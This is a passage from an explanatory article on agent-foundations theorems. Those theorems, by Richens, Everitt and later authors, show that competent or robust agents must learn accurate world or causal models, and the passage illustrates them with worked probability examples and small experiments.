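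Planning with a partial model also takes less computation. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, with 20 actions available at each step. Random search takes 20⁵ attempts on average, or 3.2 million. If a partial model narrows the options to five per step, the average falls to 3,125. But if the model leaves out an action that the task requires, the search never succeeds, so Khetarpal and colleagues also give excluded actions a small chance of being tried.

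They tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of actions, and a search program used the predictions to choose actions. With the full model, the program searched over every action. With the partial model, the language model first listed the possible actions, and the program searched over only those.

| Blocks | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
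|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Simulations needed to find a reward | none found in 4 | 2.75 |
| 3 | Steps to complete the task | not completed in 10 | 5 |
| 5 | Reward earned in the test environment | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 | Reward earned in the test environment | −0.84 | 0.21 |

These are averages over only four runs, and with seven blocks the partial model's standard deviation was 0.62, about three times its average reward. With three blocks, the partial model also needed slightly more calls to the language model than the full model did, 43 compared with 40. A perfect list of possible actions cut the partial model's calls to 16. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the researchers didn't extract either model from an agent's choices. It does support planning with explicit models, as Richens recommends, but with partial models of what matters rather than models of everything.

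Lu and colleagues work out which parts of the environment an agent's competence pins down. They test one transition at a time, making the agent choose between exactly r openings of a door in m trials and exactly r + 1. These are equally likely when p = (r + 1)/(m + 1), so the value of r at which an optimal agent switches shows roughly where p lies. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, then

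error ≤ 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

With 20 trials, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limits the error to 0.06, about half of what Theorem 1 allows. But the second term doesn't shrink as the number of trials grows, so Theorem 1 gives a better limit for very deep goals.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues used their test to certify the transitions on which the agent was competent. The agent took near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper placed at transitions that had failed the test. Like the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment, this agent planned with an explicit model, so the result may not carry over to model-free agents.

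An agent's behaviour reveals much less about the transitions that fail the test. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. The agent may have the wrong probabilities, or have the right ones and plan badly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about which.

For agents with uneven abilities, the theorem supports only a weaker version of "no model-free path". An agent that is reliably good at certain goals must have learned the transitions that those goals test, but it may be wrong about everything else. The limit on capability also weakens, because an unlearnable part of the environment restricts only agents whose goals depend on it. Lu and colleagues recommend concentrating training on bottlenecks that many tasks pass through, such as logging in to a website. Engineers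 could follow this advice with model-free or model-based agents.

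## What the results add to agent foundations

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that studies mathematically what agents, goals and world models are, and how goals and world models fit together in an agent. In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to make progress on these questions in *Selection Theorems*. Machine learning, natural selection and markets all favour agents that perform well, so if good performance provably requires some internal property, the agents these processes produce should have it. Wentworth called a proof of such a requirement a selection theorem.

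The best-known results in agent foundations concern bets. Under certain assumptions, an agent that never accepts a needlessly bad combination of bets must act as if it were maximising expected utility. This describes the agent's preferences, but not whether it knows anything about the world. Richens's theorems are about such knowledge, and he argues that two famous older results don't establish it.

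### Two older results

According to Richens and colleagues, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* proves much less than its title claims. They say it shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which Conant and Ashby count as the model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe the theorem as even weaker, showing only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state.

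But this function can be constant. Suppose a covered water tank stays at the same level in any weather as long as its valve is shut. Always keeping the valve shut is then an optimal, deterministic policy, so it counts as a model of the weather even though it is the same in rain and sunshine. Wentworth discussed this problem in 2021, and Richens cites him in both papers.

A constant policy can't pass the test in the 2025 theorem. If the sticky door opens 30% of the time, an agent that always bets on "at most k" openings in 20 trials has less than one chance in a thousand of success when k is 0, while the opposite bet is almost certain to succeed.

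Leonard Savage's 1954 representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, one can find beliefs and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. But the beliefs need not be true. A gambler who values a £1 ticket on heads at 90p and a £1 ticket on tails at 10p may be consistent, and Savage's theorem would then attribute to the gambler a 90% belief in heads even if the coin is fair.

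Richens and colleagues add that one may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, which clearly doesn't need a world model. They also object that Savage requires a ranking of all available actions, whereas a policy shows only the agent's top choice. Their other objection is that most current AI systems violate the axioms.

For these reasons, Savage's theorem can't support Richens's conclusion, but they aren't faults in the theorem, which was never meant to show that anyone's beliefs are accurate. Richens gets accuracy by assuming that the agent is competent in the real environment, which Savage doesn't need to assume.

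### The causal theorem of 2024

Richens proved his first theorem of this kind with Tom Everitt and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. It concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment, which is a set of variables that influence one another. The agent sees some or none of these variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and the variables.

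Someone then changes the environment, perhaps by fixing a variable at some value or by reversing it. The agent knows what the change is but can't practise in the new conditions. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best decision. The theorem assumes a limit on this regret for every change in a large set, including mixtures in which one change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

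Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. Suppose the records from the doctor's old ward look like this:

| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | 54% | 6% |
| No infection | 4% | 36% |

In the new ward, every patient takes a drug that prevents fever. The doctor must decide whether to give them antibiotics without examining anyone. The doctor scores 1 for treating an infected patient or leaving an uninfected one alone, and 0 otherwise. If infection causes fever, the drug has only removed a symptom, so 60% of the patients are still infected and the doctor should treat them. If fever causes infection, the infection rate falls to the rate among patients without fever, which is 6/42 or 14%, and the doctor should not treat them. The records fit both possibilities equally well, so a doctor who reliably makes the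 right choice must have information that the records don't contain.

An outsider can recover the infection rate from the doctor's decisions. Suppose patients take the fever drug with probability q and otherwise take a drug that cures every infection. If infection causes fever, the chance that a patient is infected is 0.6q. As q rises, an optimal doctor starts prescribing antibiotics when this chance passes 0.5, at q = 0.83. The outsider divides 0.5 by 0.83 and gets 0.6. If the answer is still 0.6 when a different drug gives every patient a fever, fever has no effect on infection.

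A doctor who is allowed to lose up to 0.1 in expected utility could switch anywhere between q = 0.75 and q = 0.92, which gives estimates from 0.55 to 0.67. Halving the allowed loss roughly halves the error.

The full proof starts with the variables that directly affect utility, then works back through their causes. Richens and Everitt show that an optimal agent's decisions reveal the whole causal structure behind its utility, including relations between variables the agent never observes. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, with exceptions only where the numbers happen to cancel exactly. For instance, a variable that changes how widely an outcome varies, but not its average, may never affect the best decision.

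They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change. Adapting well therefore requires the same information as having the model. Training on the old records, however many there are, can't make a doctor choose reliably in the new ward without assumptions that settle which way the causation runs.

The outsider must already know the agent's utility function and the list of variables. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which fits a system that labels images but not a robot that moves things. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this last assumption but still requires the agent to adapt to changes in its environment.

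### New environments and new goals

The 2024 theorem varies the environment while the utility stays fixed, and the 2025 theorem varies the goal within a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Their argument uses a state with two variables, X and Y, such as a patient's infection and fever at a given moment. An agent that knows the transition probabilities knows how likely each of the four combinations is after each of its actions, which is enough to plan for any goal in that environment. But almost any such set of probabilities is compatible both with X causing Y within a single step and with Y causing X. The agent can therefore be optimal for every goal in that environment without knowing which is true, but it would need to know if someone else started suppressing fevers.

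The example proves that pursuing new goals doesn't require this piece of causal knowledge. The other half of the comparison relied on the 2024 theorem, which didn't cover agents that act on their environment, like those in the 2025 theorem. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension of the 2024 theorem strengthens the comparison.

Richens and colleagues left open exactly how much causal knowledge a goal-pursuing agent needs. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) partly answers this using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: what tends to go with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. If the agent's actions count as interventions, its competence reveals their effects, which belong to the second level. Even an optimal agent's competence doesn't generally reveal answers at the third level.

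Nayebi points out that the 2024 theorem also reaches only the second level. This weakens one of the uses Richens and Everitt suggest for it. They say causal models elicited from capable agents could support formal definitions of harm, but the definition Richens co-wrote in 2022 is counterfactual, which puts it at the third level.

### Agents that randomise or can't see the state

Researchers in agent foundations saw these theorems as progress on Wentworth's programme. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, a post on the LessWrong forum, presents the 2024 result as a selection theorem for world models and groups it with hoped-for theorems about search and modularity. Others have since tried to prove similar results from weaker assumptions.

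Cifuentes lets the agent of the 2025 theorem randomise. The outsider now needs to know how often the agent chooses each branch, and looks for the last threshold at which it chooses "more than k" at least as often as "at most k". With m trials and a failure rate δ below 0.5,

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For a door that opens 30% of the time, with 20 trials and δ = 0.2, this limits the error to 0.23, about twice the limit for a deterministic agent. With 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.022 for an agent that randomises and 0.016 for a deterministic one. Randomising therefore raises the limit only slightly at great depth, unless δ is close to 0.5, where L grows without limit.

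Cifuentes's separate result, on goals made of just two sequences, applies to deterministic agents. The two sequences might be "the door opens r times in a row" and "the door stays shut 20 times in a row". If the door opens with probability p = 0.3, the chance that it stays shut 20 times is 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008. The chance of five openings is higher, at 0.0024, and the chance of six is slightly lower, at 0.0007. An optimal agent therefore pursues the openings when r = 5 and the other sequence when r = 6. From this switch, an outsider can infer that p is between 0.276 and 0.302. At the same depth, the original procedure's possible estimates were 0.05 apart. As depth n grows, the error in Cifuentes's result shrinks in proportion to log n / n, compared with 1/√n in the general bound of the 2025 theorem.

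The agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals, but it must judge correctly between two very unlikely outcomes. Even the best agent achieves the goal with five openings only about once in 400 attempts, so an observer could learn very little from an ordinary record of successes and failures about whether the agent meets the guarantee.

The theorem for randomising agents also holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the agent only has to judge which branch is more likely and can act at random after that.

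Cifuentes notes that this result depends on two conditions. First, the goals refer to the true state of the door, so the agent can succeed without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. Second, the agent isn't penalized for being slow. An agent with a deadline couldn't rely on wandering, and the proof might fail. The guarantee must still hold for every goal in the set, as in the original theorem.

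### Average competence and memory

Nayebi drops that last requirement. The agent may fail completely on some goals as long as its average failure rate is low, and it may randomise. How tightly a low failure rate limits wrong choices then depends on how lopsided each bet is. If one branch has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%, always choosing the worse one gives a failure rate of 0.75. An agent whose failure rate on such a bet is 0.05 must therefore choose wrongly less than 7% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent can choose wrongly every time and have a failure rate of only 0.04.

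To estimate p, the outsider counts how often the agent chooses "more than k" across all the thresholds, subtracts 0.5 and divides by the number of trials. For the optimal agent with a door that opens 30% of the time, this gives 5.5/20, the same estimate as before.

An average failure rate is a more realistic standard, but under it the 2025 theorem loses one of its most striking conclusions, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Suppose an agent with 1,000 trials switches 50 thresholds too late. Even if it were certain to fail at all 50, its average failure rate would be only 0.05, yet the estimate of p would be off by 0.05. Deeper goals don't help, since an agent could misplace its switch by the same fraction of a million thresholds. The error is also an average over all transitions, so the agent could still be badly wrong about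 a few of them.

For partly observed environments, Nayebi uses goals stated in terms of observations, the case that Cifuentes had set aside. After seeing some history of observations and actions, the agent bets on whether a fixed sequence of further actions will produce a certain kind of observation. The environment then carries out the actions.

Imagine two corridors that end in identical-looking doors. One door opens 80% of the time and the other 20%, and an agent must bet on whether the door in front of it will open. If it can't remember which corridor it came down, it must bet the same way in both, and its failure rate across the two will average 50% however it bets. If it fails less often than that, its memory must distinguish the two histories at least some of the time. Nayebi proves a general version of this and calls such memory belief-like, because the agent must retain whatever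 its past implies about what will happen next.

These bets show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely, so an optimal agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. This resembles a standard way of eliciting a person's beliefs, but here the agent's average success limits how far its beliefs can be from the truth.

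However, competence now means little more than predicting well. In the partly observed case, the agent's only action is to place its bet. It is unsurprising that an agent that predicts well must keep the information that prediction requires, although the exact bounds are new. Nayebi still assumes a specified family of tests, and acknowledges that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will draw distinctions its goals never test.

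The same method yields several other properties sought in Wentworth's programme. If the right bet depends on which of several hidden regimes is in force, the agent's memory must track the regime. Nayebi compares this to the way moods affect behaviour, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything. Two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and remember nothing superfluous, must have equivalent memories. Nayebi also derives "informational modularity" from tests that fall into separate groups. The term means only that the memory keeps the distinctions each group requires. A single undivided memory could do that, so the theorem doesn't show that capable agents have separate parts.

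### Agents that must work out where they are

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, object that Richens's theorems give the agent a label for its task or environment. The outsider recovers the world model by changing the label and watching how the policy changes. A real robot may have to discover for itself that its wheels are slipping. Yamin and colleagues remove the label for the environment (which they call the "domain") and ask what the agent must then hold in memory. They still tell the agent its goal, and they require it to be near-optimal for every goal in every domain.

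Yamin and colleagues' first theorem concerns a state that the agent must pass through in two domains, where the right actions in one are wrong in the other. When a near-optimal agent reaches that state, its memory must differ between the domains. The difference is measured from 0 to 1, where 0 means each possible memory is equally likely in both domains and 1 means no memory occurs in both. Suppose the agent always reaches the state, loses at least 0.5 by acting wrongly there, and loses at most 0.05 overall in either domain. Ignoring any discount for delay, the difference must be at least 0.8.

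They tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it could have achieved by guessing. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When these agents first reached the fork, a probe couldn't detect from their activations whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried an arm and come back, the probe was correct at least 97% of the time.

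This shows that the agents remembered what they had discovered, but it doesn't really test the theorem. The theorem compares each agent with the best policy for its domain, which never takes a wrong turn. An agent that reaches the fork with no evidence about the controls can't match that policy in both domains, so no unlabelled agent in ForkWorld is close enough to optimal for the theorem to apply. It would apply if the agent could test the controls in the corridor, before reaching the fork.

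A second theorem gives conditions under which someone could decode the domain's transition probabilities from the agent's memory. It assumes the memory is already good enough to predict the values of certain one-step goals, chosen so that their values reveal what is likely to happen next. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and Yamin and colleagues don't derive the assumption from the agent's competence. In ForkWorld, a decoder using one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome.

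Richens and Everitt anticipated the objection about labels. They argue that coping with a known change is strictly easier than coping with an unknown one, since an agent that doesn't need the label can ignore it. The harder task must therefore require any knowledge that the easier one does.

That reply works for an agent that must act well immediately. It is less convincing for one that can explore, because the new environment then supplies some of the missing knowledge. An agent that can try one arm of the fork and turn back doesn't need to know beforehand which way the controls work. Richens and Everitt allow for this in their discussion of transfer learning, concluding only that the causal model must be identifiable from the original training data combined with data from the new environments.
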